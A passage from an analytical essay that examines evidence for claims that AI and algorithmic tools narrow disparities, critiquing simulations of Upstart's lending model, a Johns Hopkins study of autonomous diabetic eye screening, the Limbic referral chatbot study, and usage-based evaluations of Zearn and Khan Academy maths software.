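| New model | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Strong baseline | 55% | 40% | 15 |
| Weak baseline | 50% | 30% | 20 |

Compared with the strong baseline, the new model raises approvals of disadvantaged applicants by 10 points and narrows the gap by 5. Compared with the weak baseline, both figures double, although the new model makes the same decisions.

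Upstart's own annual reports contain a real example of this. They use a much simpler baseline than the one with 1,400 variables. The *2022 Access to Credit Report* used a baseline model with six inputs, including credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio, and put the gain in approvals at 44%. The *2023 Access to Credit Report* (2024) then disclosed an error in the earlier calibration, the adjustment that sets both models to a similar level of risk. The error had made the traditional model look better than it was, and correcting it raised the 2022 gain from 44% to 93%.

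The table gives the increase in approvals over the traditional model for each year. The last two rows come from Upstart's *2024 Access to Credit Report* (2025) and *2025 Access to Credit Report*.

| Year simulated | All applicants | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, as first published | 44% | 35% | 46% |
| 2022, corrected | 93% | 91% | 110% |
| 2023 | 101% | 116% | 123% |
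| 2024 | 43% | 52% | 57% |
| 2025 | 41% | 52% | 46% |

The first version of the 2022 figures implies that Black applicants gained less than average, which would leave them with a smaller share of approvals than under the traditional model. After the correction they gained almost the same as everyone else, so the calibration affected the conclusion about equity as well as the size of the gain. The overall gain fell from 101% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. Upstart's 2024 report does not explain the drop, which could come from the applicants, the market or either of the models. Upstart does not ask applicants their race, so all the racial figures are estimates based on surnames and addresses.

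Di Maggio and colleagues compared the same loans with more than one baseline. Of the borrowers with credit scores below 660 whom Upstart's platform had funded, the traditional model would have rejected about 25%. A large bank's rule, a grid of credit score and debt-to-income ratio, would have rejected all of them. The journal version of *Invisible Primes* instead starts with the low-score applicants whom traditional models reject, and reports that the platform approves 15–30% of them.

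The baseline also determines how much of the gain is due to AI. Di Maggio and colleagues measured how well each model ranked people who defaulted above people who repaid, on a scale where random guessing scores 50%. The traditional model scored about 60%, the same kind of model with the extra data about 64%, and Upstart's about 66%. So about two-thirds of the improvement came from the data, which a lender could use without machine learning. The Bureau's 2019 figures combine the effects of the data and the machine learning.

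What matters to a borrower is what would have happened without Upstart. A hypothetical model is only a rough guide to that, because an applicant rejected under that model might still get a loan from another lender or a relative.

### People whom the old rule refused

A simulation can show that a new model would have approved someone the old rule refused, but not whether that person would have repaid, because no loan was made. Analysts normally estimate repayment from the records of approved people who look similar on paper. This works badly if the old decisions drew on information outside the records. For example, a loan officer may have refused an applicant who had just lost a job, while the file still shows a good salary. The simulation would count that applicant as a safe borrower whom the old rule had overlooked. If such cases are more common in one group, the estimated effect on the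 gap between groups will also be wrong.

Upstart's case is unusual because its model made the real decisions and the traditional model was hypothetical. Repayment records therefore exist for people whom Upstart approved and the traditional model would have refused, but not for people whom Upstart refused and the traditional model would have approved. The monitor also lacked repayment records for refused applicants when it tested alternative models, and it considered it impractical to simulate how they would have performed. Its tests suggested that Upstart's model overestimated default, in which case some of the people the model refused would have repaid.

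Di Maggio and colleagues partly addressed this problem by following refused applicants' credit files for up to a year. Refused applicants who found a personal loan elsewhere were more likely to default on a credit card than people whom Upstart had funded. This may mean that Upstart had spotted a real risk. But the other lenders may have charged them more, and a more expensive loan can itself cause a default. A lender could get cleaner evidence by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse and seeing who repays, though it must be willing to bear the losses.

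Simulations also leave out people who never applied. The Bureau's 2019 post estimated that 26 million Americans had no credit history with a nationwide credit bureau. Extra data might help them most, but *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* notes that financial technology lenders still lend mainly to people with a formal credit history.

### Changing the target of a health algorithm

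The best-known simulation of this kind in health care comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). The paper analyzes scores at a large academic hospital from a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex needs. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

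The study's most quoted figure is that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation requires knowing how sick each patient turned out to be, so it measures the size of the bias and does not predict what any usable algorithm would do.

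To estimate the effect of changing the target, the researchers trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% of scores when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then tried a target that combined cost and health, using records of about 3.7 million insured patients. With this target, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%.

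This result was also calculated from records. No published study appears to have followed patients after a hospital changed the target, to see how many more Black patients joined the programme or whether their health improved. Missing outcomes are less of a problem here than in lending, because hospitals record diagnoses whether or not the algorithm selects someone, though people who see doctors less often have fewer recorded diagnoses. The larger unknown is how many selected patients benefit, since a doctor may have to approve the referral, the patient has to accept, and the programme has to work. If half of the selected patients enrol and the programme improves the health of one in ten of those, selecting 100 more Black patients improves the health of 5.

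Loan approval likewise doesn't always leave applicants better off. They may decline the offer, or take the loan and end up worse off because they can't repay it. Di Maggio and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of real loans. Upstart automatically refused applicants whose debt payments exceeded half their income, so the researchers compared people just below that limit with people just above it. They report that getting a loan made people about 20% less likely to default on a credit card and more likely to get a mortgage. The reported effect on defaults is hard to believe. If the figure is in percentage points, as is usual for this method, it is larger than the share of low-score applicants who fell behind on a card within a year, which was 17%. Only about one in five applicants just below the limit got a loan, so the method multiplies any difference between the two sides by about five,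 including differences due to chance. Even a correct estimate would show only that loans helped people near the limit, not whether any gap between groups had narrowed.

### What simulation does well

Simulation is an inexpensive way to reject a bad model before it affects anyone. Upstart's monitor could try many models on a random sample of 100,000 applicants and discard most of them because they were too inaccurate or did not reduce the disparity. Doing this with live loans would have taken years and cost borrowers and investors money. In the hospital study, comparing targets showed that predicting illness instead of cost, a choice that might seem technical, nearly doubled the share of Black patients at the top of the list.

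A simulation can also identify who would lose. In the simulations by Di Maggio and colleagues, applicants whom only the traditional model would have approved tended to be older, with longer credit histories, and were less likely to have attended college. These losses aren't visible in an average gain in approvals, but a lender can find the people affected before launch by listing everyone whom only the traditional model approves.

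Developers can also use simulation to test their own fixes. Before the monitoring began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and adjusted how its model treated colleges that mostly serve one minority group. The monitor did not test whether these changes affected the disparities it later measured. Upstart could have measured their effect on approvals by running the old and new versions of its model on the same applications.

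## Comparisons of sites that adopted AI with sites that did not

Simulations leave out what happens after an algorithm goes live, such as patients turning down a test or staff ignoring a recommendation. Researchers can account for these effects by comparing sites that adopted a system with sites that did not. Two companies cite such studies as evidence that their products make health care fairer. Digital Diagnostics makes an eye test for people with diabetes, and Limbic makes a chatbot that helps people refer themselves for talking therapy.

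### Eye tests at Johns Hopkins

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices. American guidelines therefore recommend a yearly eye examination, but many patients skip it, partly because it usually requires a separate trip to an eye specialist. Digital Diagnostics' LumineticsCore system analyses retinal photographs that staff take in a primary care clinic and gives a result without a specialist's review. Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American health system with more than 30 primary care sites, began installing it at some of them in 2020.

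*Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared clinics that had the test by 2021 with clinics that never had it. The study included every adult with diabetes in the system's care, 17,674 people in 2019 and 17,590 in 2021. About 5,500 a year attended AI clinics and about 12,000 attended the others. The table shows the share who had an eye test during the year.

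| Patients | AI clinics, 2019 | AI clinics, 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 | Other clinics, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46.1% | 54.5% | 40.4% | 40.3% |
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | 40.9% | 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | 40.5% | 40.4% |

From the top row, the difference-in-differences is:

(54.5 − 46.1) − (40.3 − 40.4) = 8.4 − (−0.1) = 8.5 percentage points.

This estimate assumes that without AI, the testing rate at the AI clinics would have changed as it did elsewhere, and so would have fallen from 46.1% to 46.0%. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. The two sets of clinics can start at different levels, because a fixed difference between them does not affect the estimate.

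The 8.5 points is an average over everyone with diabetes at the AI clinics, whether or not they took the AI test. After adjusting for differences between the patients, Huang and colleagues estimated the effect at 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1).

They also used regression models to estimate the change for each group of patients. Compared with the other clinics, testing at the AI clinics rose by 12.8 points among Black patients and 5.5 points among white patients, so T_D was 7.3 points larger than T_A. The paper has no test of that difference, but its confidence intervals imply a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so chance variation among patients is an unlikely explanation.

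### One year before, one year after and a pandemic between

Researchers usually check for parallel trends by looking at several years before the change, but Huang and colleagues had only one, 2019. If testing at the AI clinics had already been rising by 3 points a year, 6 of the 8.5 points would have come by 2021 without AI. The AI clinics started 5.7 points ahead even though their patients were poorer (mean household income was $63,400, against $90,200), so something about these clinics may already have favoured eye tests. Huang and colleagues don't explain how Johns Hopkins chose which clinics would get the system.

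The pandemic makes the assumption harder to trust. Huang and colleagues describe 2021 as a year of recovery from widespread problems with adherence, and clinics in different neighbourhoods could have recovered at different speeds for reasons unrelated to AI. The system may also have been unusually useful in 2021 because it let patients be tested during an ordinary visit when trips to a specialist were harder than usual to arrange. In that case, the 7.6-point effect would be real but larger than expected in a normal year.

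### What propensity weighting can and cannot remove

The patients at the comparison clinics also changed between the two years. Their mean income rose to $98,000 after adjusting for inflation, while mean income at the AI clinics did not change. The share living in the most deprived quarter of American neighbourhoods fell from 19.7% to 11.5%. The number on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, fell from 646 to 332. Any change in the testing rate at these clinics could therefore be partly due to the change in patients.

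Huang and colleagues used propensity score weighting to deal with this. A propensity score is the probability that a person with certain characteristics ends up in a particular group, and each person's weight is one divided by the probability of being in the group they are in. Suppose the AI clinics have 100 richer and 300 poorer patients, and the other clinics have 400 richer and 200 poorer ones. A richer patient has a 20% chance of being at an AI clinic, and a poorer one has a 60% chance. Each richer patient at an AI clinic therefore counts as 5 people and each poorer one as 1.67, which gives 500 richer and 500 poorer patients. The same calculation gives 500 of each at the other clinics. Both sets of clinics then have the same mix of incomes, so income can't explain a difference between them.

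The researchers weighted four groups this way, the two kinds of clinic in each of the two years, using age, gender, race, ethnicity, language, insurance, neighbourhood deprivation, family income and region. They then adjusted again with a regression on the same characteristics. The estimate fell from 8.5 points to 7.6, so the measured differences between patients explain only about one point of the gain.

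Weighting can balance only measured characteristics, and the list leaves out, for example, how long patients had had diabetes and whether they were already seeing an eye specialist. The larger problem is that the list covers only patients, while adoption was decided for whole clinics. If the AI clinics also hired a diabetes nurse or began sending reminders in 2021, the 7.6 points would include the effect of those changes. Difference-in-differences removes the effect of fixed clinic characteristics, and weighting removes measured differences between patients, but neither removes the effect of an unmeasured change that happened at the same time as the AI's adoption.

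Large weights also make estimates unstable. In 2019, only 417 patients at the AI clinics came from the least deprived quarter of neighbourhoods, compared with 3,767 at the other clinics, so those 417 had to be weighted to represent a group many times larger.

Huang and colleagues write that they are "reassured" because the effect remained after weighting, which is reasonable as far as patient mix is concerned. They also acknowledge the limits of a retrospective study and say that a randomised trial could help establish whether the AI caused the improvement. The figures for Black and white patients are less protected against differences in patient mix than the overall result, because they come from separate regression models for which the paper describes no weighting.

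### Counting clinics instead of patients

A confidence interval is reliable only if it correctly assumes which observations are independent. Huang and colleagues clustered by patient, because some patients appear in both years, but not by clinic. Whole clinics got the system at once, and patients at the same clinic share its doctors, opening hours and reminder letters, so a change such as the loss of a nurse can affect hundreds of records together.

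Suppose that, apart from the AI, clinics' testing rates change by different amounts over two years, with a standard deviation of s points. With k₁ adopting clinics and k₀ others, these differences add a standard error of

s × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₀)

to the result. More patients per clinic don't make it smaller, but more clinics do. The paper does not state how many clinics adopted the test, so the following numbers are invented. With 10 AI clinics, 20 others and s equal to 5 points, the interval around 7.6 would widen from 5.2–10.1 to about 3–12. With s equal to 10 points, it would run from just below zero to nearly 16. The overall rise in testing would probably survive clustering by clinic, but its size is less certain than the published interval implies.

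The same applies to the comparison between Black and white patients, who may have attended different AI clinics. If the clinics with the most Black patients also used the system most actively, the 7.3-point difference would partly reflect differences between clinics.

### The AI test counted as success

Huang and colleagues counted patients as tested if they had either the AI test or a dilated eye examination by an ophthalmologist, so installing the system gave patients at the AI clinics a new way to meet the target. This definition is defensible because the guidelines recommend an annual eye test and insurers monitor whether patients get one. However, it makes the outcome a process measure, several steps removed from preventing vision loss.

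Patients with a positive AI result still have to make the trip to an ophthalmologist that the system was meant to spare them, while patients tested by an ophthalmologist have already reached someone who can arrange treatment. Suppose the clinics test 100 more people, 20 of whom have eye disease. The system detected 87% of cases in its main trial, so at that rate it would find about 17 of the 20. If half of those 17 then see a specialist, about 9 people benefit. If richer patients are more likely to make that trip, the gap in treatment could grow while the gap in testing shrinks. Huang and colleagues say the follow-up rate still needs to be measured.

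Some of the extra tests may also have replaced examinations that the records missed. As the paper words its definition, a visit to an optometrist would not count, so a patient who switched from a local optometrist to the AI test would look newly tested.

### Which gap to report

The paper's title claims greater health equity, and its abstract supports this with the gap in testing rates between Asian and Black patients, which shrank from 15.6 points to 3.5 at the AI clinics. This is an unusual comparison to choose, because about nine in ten patients at those clinics were Black or white. Those two groups' testing rates were only 0.2 points apart in 2019, and by 2021 the rate for Black patients was 6.4 points higher than the rate for white patients.

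The paper divides patients into six racial categories, which make 15 possible pairs, and also by insurance, language, ethnicity, neighbourhood and other characteristics. The table shows seven of the gaps that can be calculated from its figures. A positive number means the first group had the higher testing rate. The second column gives the size of the smaller group at the AI clinics in 2019.

| Gap, in percentage points | Smaller group | AI clinics, 2019 → 2021 | Other clinics, 2019 → 2021 |
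|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native over Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 15 | 37.3 → 20.5 | −10.9 → −5.0 |
| Military insurance over Medicaid | 295 | 32.9 → 21.1 | 14.6 → 18.4 |
| Asian over Black | 190 | 15.6 → 3.5 | 2.5 → 1.6 |
| Least deprived over most deprived neighbourhoods | 417 | 8.4 → −1.2 | −2.0 → 1.6 |
| White over Black | 2,411 | 0.2 → −6.4 | −0.4 → 0.7 |
| English speakers over others | 112 | 0.6 → 7.0 | 3.5 → 2.8 |
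| Non-Hispanic over Hispanic | 139 | −0.5 → 5.7 | 5.0 → 2.0 |

In their results section, Huang and colleagues picked the widest gap of 2019 in several categories and reported that it had shrunk. Gaps chosen this way tend to shrink even if nothing else happens, because luck can push a small group's rate far from its usual level in one year, and the rate tends to drift back the next. Of the 15 Pacific Islander patients at the AI clinics in 2019, 4 had an eye test. In 2021, 6 out of 13 did. Huang and colleagues list this 19-point rise among the "significant outsize increases", although its confidence interval runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 56.

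This kind of luck doesn't explain why the gap between Asian and Black patients closed, because the Asian rate stayed at about 61% in both years while the Black rate rose. But the 61% for 2019 comes from only 190 patients, with a margin of error of about 7 points, and the rate for Asian patients at the other clinics was 43%. Comparing Black patients with Asian patients makes the Black patients' gain look like catching up, when they had not been behind the largest other group.

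Two gaps widened at the AI clinics. Patients who did not speak English fell 7 points behind English speakers, and Hispanic patients fell nearly 6 points behind everyone else. Huang and colleagues mention that non-English speakers "barely" improved and suggest mistrust of AI as a possible reason, but they don't report that the gap grew. These groups are small enough that chance could explain the widening. The Asian group is not much larger, so the same caution applies to the gap reported in the abstract.

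The evidence on insurance and neighbourhood fits the title better. Testing among Medicaid patients at the AI clinics rose from 30.2% to 43.8%, and the gap between the most and least deprived neighbourhoods closed, while the corresponding gaps at the other clinics grew. These results would be expected if transport and time off work keep people from having eye tests, as earlier research with Black patients had found. However, nearly half of the comparison clinics' Medicaid patients had left by 2021, so the fall in testing among those who remained, from 36.2% to 31.6%, may partly reflect who left.

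There is still a case that the system improves equity, even without a racial gap at Johns Hopkins. Black people with type 2 diabetes are more likely than white people to develop retinal disease, so they have more to gain from testing. Minority groups also have lower rates of eye examinations nationally, and a system that raises testing most among Black patients could narrow that gap if it has the same effect elsewhere. The study did not observe this narrowing, which is a prediction from the Johns Hopkins results.

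### How the result changed as people repeated it

Michael Abràmoff, one of the authors, is the founder and executive chairman of Digital Diagnostics. The company's announcement, Digital Diagnostics' *Nature Study* (2024), discloses this role. Despite the announcement's title, the paper appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, not *Nature*. In the abstract, the authors write that AI "is associated with" better testing and equity, but on its web page *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, the company states that the study "demonstrates" that its product increases both.

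Five months after the Johns Hopkins study came out, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) made a stronger claim about the AI's effect on disparities. The paper, funded by Digital Diagnostics, tested a version of the product that works with a cheaper camera. Its introduction cites the Johns Hopkins study for the statement that the AI "removes racial and ethnic access disparities". It later states that randomised trials have already established that the technology reduces health disparities, citing the ACCESS trial, which randomised young people with diabetes to the AI test or a referral, and the Johns Hopkins study, which did not randomise anyone. A passage on limitations describes the two more accurately, as trials and retrospective studies.

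### A referral chatbot in English mental health services

NHS Talking Therapies is the National Health Service's programme in England for people with anxiety and depression. In 2021 about 1.74 million people entered it by referral, and 72% of them referred themselves. Limbic Access is a chatbot on a local service's website that collects the details the service needs and gives people the standard symptom questionnaires, which staff would otherwise go through at the first assessment.

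Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that did not. For both groups, they counted referrals in the quarter before each launch and the quarter after it. The launches happened at different times, so a single seasonal swing or news event could not produce the whole result. In the preprint, referrals rose by 15% at the adopting services and 6% at the others. A revised version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2024.

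The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, an independent review of the published version, reports that referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 at the adopting services and from 30,425 to 32,240 at the others. The rise at the adopting services is 17.5%, not 15%. The counts are probably right, because they reproduce the test statistic in the preprint, and it is unclear where the 15% came from. If the 15% is a mistake, it makes the chatbot look less effective than it was. Had the adopting services grown at the same rate as the others, they would have had about 32,500 referrals. They received roughly 3,550 more than that, or about 250 per service in three months.

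The preprint matched each adopting service to one with a similar number of referrals. It considered only services with an online referral form, so it compared two ways of self-referring on a website. According to the Mental Elf, the published version also matched services on recovery rates and waiting times. This is better, but the published criteria still don't include the area's ethnic mix, which matters for a claim about ethnic minorities.

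Matching on one quarter is also weak because a service short of referrals has a good reason to buy a tool meant to increase them. If the shortage was temporary, referrals would recover in the next quarter with or without the chatbot. A comparison service with the same number of referrals might be at its normal level, so no similar rise would be expected.

The statistical test also treated each of the 129,400 referrals as independent, although they came from only 28 services. An average adopting service had about 2,200 referrals in the first quarter. If referrals were independent, chance would change that total by only about 3% between quarters. But services also gain and lose staff, change opening hours and run publicity campaigns. If such changes made services' growth vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the margin of error on the difference between adopting and non-adopting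 services would be about 11 points either way, as large as the reported effect.

Habicht and colleagues acknowledge that services willing to adopt a chatbot may be more innovative in general. They reply that none of the adopting services introduced it as part of a wider digital programme, and that referrals rose soon after each launch. They also repeated the analysis with self-referrals alone, in case doctors' referrals explained the growth. These defences are reasonable, and the timing of the rise is the most persuasive. An innovative culture would not usually produce a jump in one particular quarter, although a publicity drive at launch might.

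It is unclear how much of the effect comes from AI, because the chatbot opens by itself, while visitors to the other websites had to find the form. A plain form that popped up in the same way might have captured some of the gain. The published version adds a separate randomised experiment that compared the chatbot with an ordinary form and with a chatbot without AI. Participants rated the AI chatbot best, but they were imagining that they needed a referral. The experiment measured their opinions of the tool, so it could not show how many people would have completed a real referral.

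### The minority results and their control group

The preprint did not use a control group to support its claim about equity. Habicht and colleagues reported that referrals at the adopting services rose by 31% among ethnic minorities, 30% among bisexual people and 235% among non-binary people, compared with 15% among white people and 14% among heterosexual people. A national campaign aimed at minorities could have produced the same pattern.

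The published version includes the missing comparison. *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025), from NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use, lists the figures for how much referrals changed in each group.

| Group | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
|---|---|---|
| Asian and Asian British | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British | +40% | +4% |
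| Non-binary | +179% | −5% |

Comparing services that adopted the AI with services that did not is an improvement on the preprint, and it makes a national trend an unlikely explanation. Other differences between the two sets of services could still explain the result, such as outreach to local minority groups at the time of the launch.

The most striking increase, among non-binary people, is based on the fewest people. Neither the assessment papers nor the independent reviews include the counts behind the 179% figure. The confidence interval around the preprint's 235% implies roughly 100 referrals before the launches and 335 after. If the published version started from a similar number, 179% would mean about 180 more referrals, or 13 per service, out of a total increase of more than 5,000.

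A change in record-keeping could also explain part of this. A service may never ask people who phone about their gender identity, whereas a chatbot can ask everyone. More non-binary people would then appear in the data without more of them seeking help. Habicht and colleagues argue that differences in reporting are not a concern, because the figures come from a national dataset with quality checks. Those checks can find missing or invalid entries, but they can't ensure that every service asks the question the same way.

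The study's title is about closing a gap, but its data are numbers of referrals, with no figures for how many people in each group needed help. In the preprint, referrals rose 15% for white people and 31% for ethnic minorities. With those rises, the difference in referrals per head between the two groups would have shrunk only if the minority rate was already about half the white rate or more. Otherwise the difference would have grown, although the ratio would have improved. Anyone with census figures for the 14 areas could check which happened.

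### From referrals to care

In their preprint, Habicht and colleagues estimate that about 14,000 additional patients "found their way into treatment" because of the chatbot. But their data were referrals, and only some people who are referred go on to therapy after an assessment. They checked that the share of referred people who got an assessment had not fallen relative to the matched services. If that share held steady while referrals rose, more people were assessed. However, with only 14 services on each side, the check could have missed a moderate fall, and the preprint does not break it down by ethnicity or gender.

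In *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, a commentary published alongside the study in Nature Medicine, Sin (2024) called the results positive but asked "to what end?", because more referrals might only move the bottleneck to a later stage. Sin added that the most marginalised people, such as those with severe symptoms or no internet access, may not refer themselves online.

Sin's commentary also weakens the researchers' explanation for the larger gains among minorities. They analysed comments from 42,332 people who had used the chatbot and concluded that its "human-free" nature was a main attraction. Non-binary and other gender-minority users mentioned this more often than men and women (12.4% versus 8.9%). But, as Sin notes, the online form at the comparison services involved no human either, so this can't be what made the difference. The comments averaged 51 characters, according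 to the Mental Elf, and came only from people who had completed a referral with the chatbot, so they don't show what put other people off.

Five of the preprint's six authors worked for Limbic and held shares in it, and the sixth was a paid consultant. The same six people wrote the published version. In NICE's *Committee discussion*, the committee that assessed the chatbot for the NHS noted that most of the people who wrote the published evidence had links to the company. It decided that this "did not invalidate the findings" but showed the need for independent research. The committee also recorded clinical experts' view that referrals from ethnic minorities had increased since services began using such tools. This view supports the result but is not a measurement of it.

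Limbic's own summaries tend to leave out the published control figures. Its post *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI* compares the overall 15% increase with the 6% at the matched services, but gives the increases for minorities without control figures. *Equity in behavioral healthcare*, which Limbic aimed at American clinics, describes referrals as care, reporting a 40% increase in Black and Asian people "accessing care" and a "massive" 179% increase among non-binary people.

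### Attempts to repeat the results

Nobody appears to have repeated the Johns Hopkins comparison in another health system. *AI boosts diabetic eye care access*, in The Ophthalmologist, describes a later Johns Hopkins study of the next step, from primary care to the eye specialist. It covered 3,745 adults with diabetes whom either a clinician or the AI had referred. The two groups differ by design. According to the abstract of *Autonomous AI for diabetic eye disease at primary care improves ophthalmic access*, the AI route led to a referral only after a positive result or an unreadable image, while clinicians could refer patients without either. The study can describe who arrives by each route, but it can't replace the missing figures for clinics with and without the system.

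More relevant evidence may come from American community health centres, which treat many uninsured and low-income patients. Fewer than a third of them offer eye care on site. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*, a protocol from October 2025, describes a trial of AI eye tests in these centres. It will be important to follow patients beyond the test, because the benefit of AI screening can be lost in several ways. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, list unreadable images, delayed results, missed referrals and too little capacity for treatment among them.

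The NHS evidence on referrals has not grown much either. In July 2025 NICE allowed services to use Limbic Access and a rival chatbot, Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant, on condition that they collect more evidence. The assessment papers still list as a research question whether such tools improve access to NHS Talking Therapies. Limbic is sponsoring an observational study, planned for 300,000 people, that compares its chatbot with other ways of self-referring. Its main outcomes are symptoms and the length of assessments, not who refers themselves. A randomised trial with about 5,000 participants, also sponsored by Limbic, compares two versions of the chatbot, so it has no group without a chatbot.

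Wysa told NICE that referrals from Asian and Asian British people were higher with its chatbot than in a matched group who used an ordinary online form. This comes closest to a second finding in the same direction, but the company has not published it, and NICE's committee wrote that none of Wysa's data was comparative.

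## Comparisons of people who used a tool more with people who used it less

Many school districts give every pupil an account on the same software, which leaves no sites without it for comparison. Developers and evaluators then often sort pupils by minutes or lessons per week, compare their test score gains, and credit the software with the heavier users' larger gains. Huang, Khanani and Walters used a version of this design in *The Impact of Zearn Math on Student Achievement in Virginia* to evaluate Zearn, a maths program for schools. Pupils who completed three or more lessons a week did better than similar pupils with little or no use, and this held in every demographic subgroup examined.

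### How motivation alone can produce the pattern

Suppose that 1,000 pupils get an app that teaches them nothing. Of these, 200 are keen on maths and gain 12 points on a test over the year, while the other 800 gain 8 points. Among the keen pupils, 40 use the app for at least half an hour a week. Among the others, only 10 do. The 50 heavy users gain an average of

(40 × 12 + 10 × 8) / 50 = 11.2 points,

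and the remaining 950 pupils gain an average of 8.7. The company could truthfully report that pupils who used the app as recommended learned 29% more than the rest, although nobody learned anything from it.

School support can have the same effect. If a school hires a maths specialist who also insists that everybody logs in each week, its pupils will use the tool heavily and learn more, but the specialist rather than the tool may be responsible for all of the extra learning.

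Researchers usually try to address this by matching each heavy user to a light user with the same starting score, grade and background. In the example, matching would change nothing if the keen pupils started with the same scores as everyone else. Pane, Doss and colleagues explain in *Efficacy of Zearn Math over two years in grades 3 to 5* why matching is especially doubtful here. Two matched pupils may look identical in the data, but whatever led one to use the software far more than the other (motivation, a teacher, a school's timetable) could also affect how much they learn.

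Comparing heavy and light users within subgroups doesn't help much either. Pupils who are keen on maths, rich or poor, tend to use a maths app more and score higher, so heavy users would outperform light users in both groups even if the app were useless. A company could then wrongly report that its product benefits pupils of every background.

### The 5 per cent

Studies of this kind usually report gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of pupils are within one SD of the average, and a gain of 0.26 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

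Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free online lessons and practice, reported a gain for pupils who used its maths software as recommended, for at least 30 minutes a week. In Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), the education writer Laurence Holt pointed out that only 4.7% of the pupils in the study did so. Studies of three other maths programs (DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL) reported gains of 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations, also for pupils who used them as recommended. According to Holt, the share of pupils who did was similarly low, and developers tend to put it in a footnote if they report it at all.

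The Khan Academy figures come from *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*, by three of its own researchers (Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill, 2022). The paper covers 181,359 pupils in 99 American districts in 2020–21. Of these, 8,587 (4.7%) reached the recommended level of use and 41% never used the software. The pandemic disrupted that school year but doesn't seem to explain the low use, because only about 5.5% of pupils reached the recommended level the following year, based on the counts in Khan Academy's *Elevating Math Scores* (2023).

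Even at face value, the gain is small when it is averaged over everybody. Grimaldi and colleagues also estimated a gain of 0.15 SD for the 9% of pupils who practised for 15 to 29 minutes a week. If the remaining pupils gained nothing, the average is

0.047 × 0.26 + 0.09 × 0.15 ≈ 0.03 SD.

The 0.26 may still reflect confounding. The heavy users also improved faster in reading, which the researchers recognised as a sign of confounding because maths practice should not cause it. They subtracted the heavy users' advantage in reading from their advantage in maths, which left 0.26. This removes the effect of general motivation or helpful parents, as long as these help equally in both subjects. As the researchers acknowledge, it does not remove the effect of anything that helps only in maths, such as a good maths teacher. Such a teacher is a particular concern here because 57% of the variation in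 use lay between teachers, schools and districts.

They also divided the gain by the spread of growth among pupils who had started the year with the same score, rather than by the usual spread of scores. Growth varies less than scores do, so this gives a larger number. If autumn and spring scores have a correlation of 0.85, a gain of 0.26 in their unit is about half as large in the usual one.

The programs discussed so far are older adaptive software, not AI as most people now use the word. Khan Academy's software uses a pupil's test scores to suggest exercises at that level and shows prewritten hints. Zearn takes pupils through a set sequence of lessons and gives extra help after mistakes. DreamBox, i-Ready and IXL are the same kind of software. Khanmigo, which Khan Academy launched in 2023, is a chatbot built on a large language model, and it composes its replies to whatever a pupil types.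 The studies of the older programs therefore don't show what AI tutors do. They matter here because the same platforms now include AI tutors, and their developers hold the same kind of usage records.

### Who the heavy users were

Holt warned that districts buying such software to narrow gaps may be widening them, because in some studies the heavy users were richer and higher-achieving than other pupils. Holt's example was Zearn in Washington, DC.

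*Efficacy Analysis of Zearn Math in DC Public Schools* (2022), the underlying study, is by Zearn staff members Szatrowski, Rickel and Rosemond. Across three school years, they matched 990 pupils who averaged three or more lessons a week to pupils who averaged less than one. The heavy users' scores grew 36% more, which the researchers equate with 10.5 extra weeks of learning. The table compares the heavy users in this study and in Khan Academy's with all the pupils in the respective district or study. "At-risk" is the city's term for pupils who, for example, are homeless, in foster care or in families that receive welfare payments.

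| Program and group | Share of heavy users | Share of all pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Zearn, Washington: at-risk | 16% | 45% |
| Zearn, Washington: Black or Latino | 47% | 78% |
| Khan Academy: in high-poverty schools | 56% | 52% |
| Khan Academy: Black | 8% | 12% |
| Khan Academy: Hispanic | 43% | 35% |
| Khan Academy: in districts with many English learners | 24% | 7% |

Based on these shares, at-risk pupils in Washington were only about a quarter as likely as other pupils to be among the matched heavy users. If Zearn had raised every heavy user's score by the same amount and done nothing for anyone else, the gap between at-risk pupils and others would have grown. Szatrowski and colleagues mapped the schools and found that use was highest in the city's wealthiest wards and highest-achieving schools. They argue that Zearn could still narrow gaps if the poorest schools used it more, because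 pupils who started furthest behind gained most. This forecast relies on the comparison of heavy and light users. When they compared the same pupils across years of heavier and lighter use, the result for at-risk pupils was not statistically significant.

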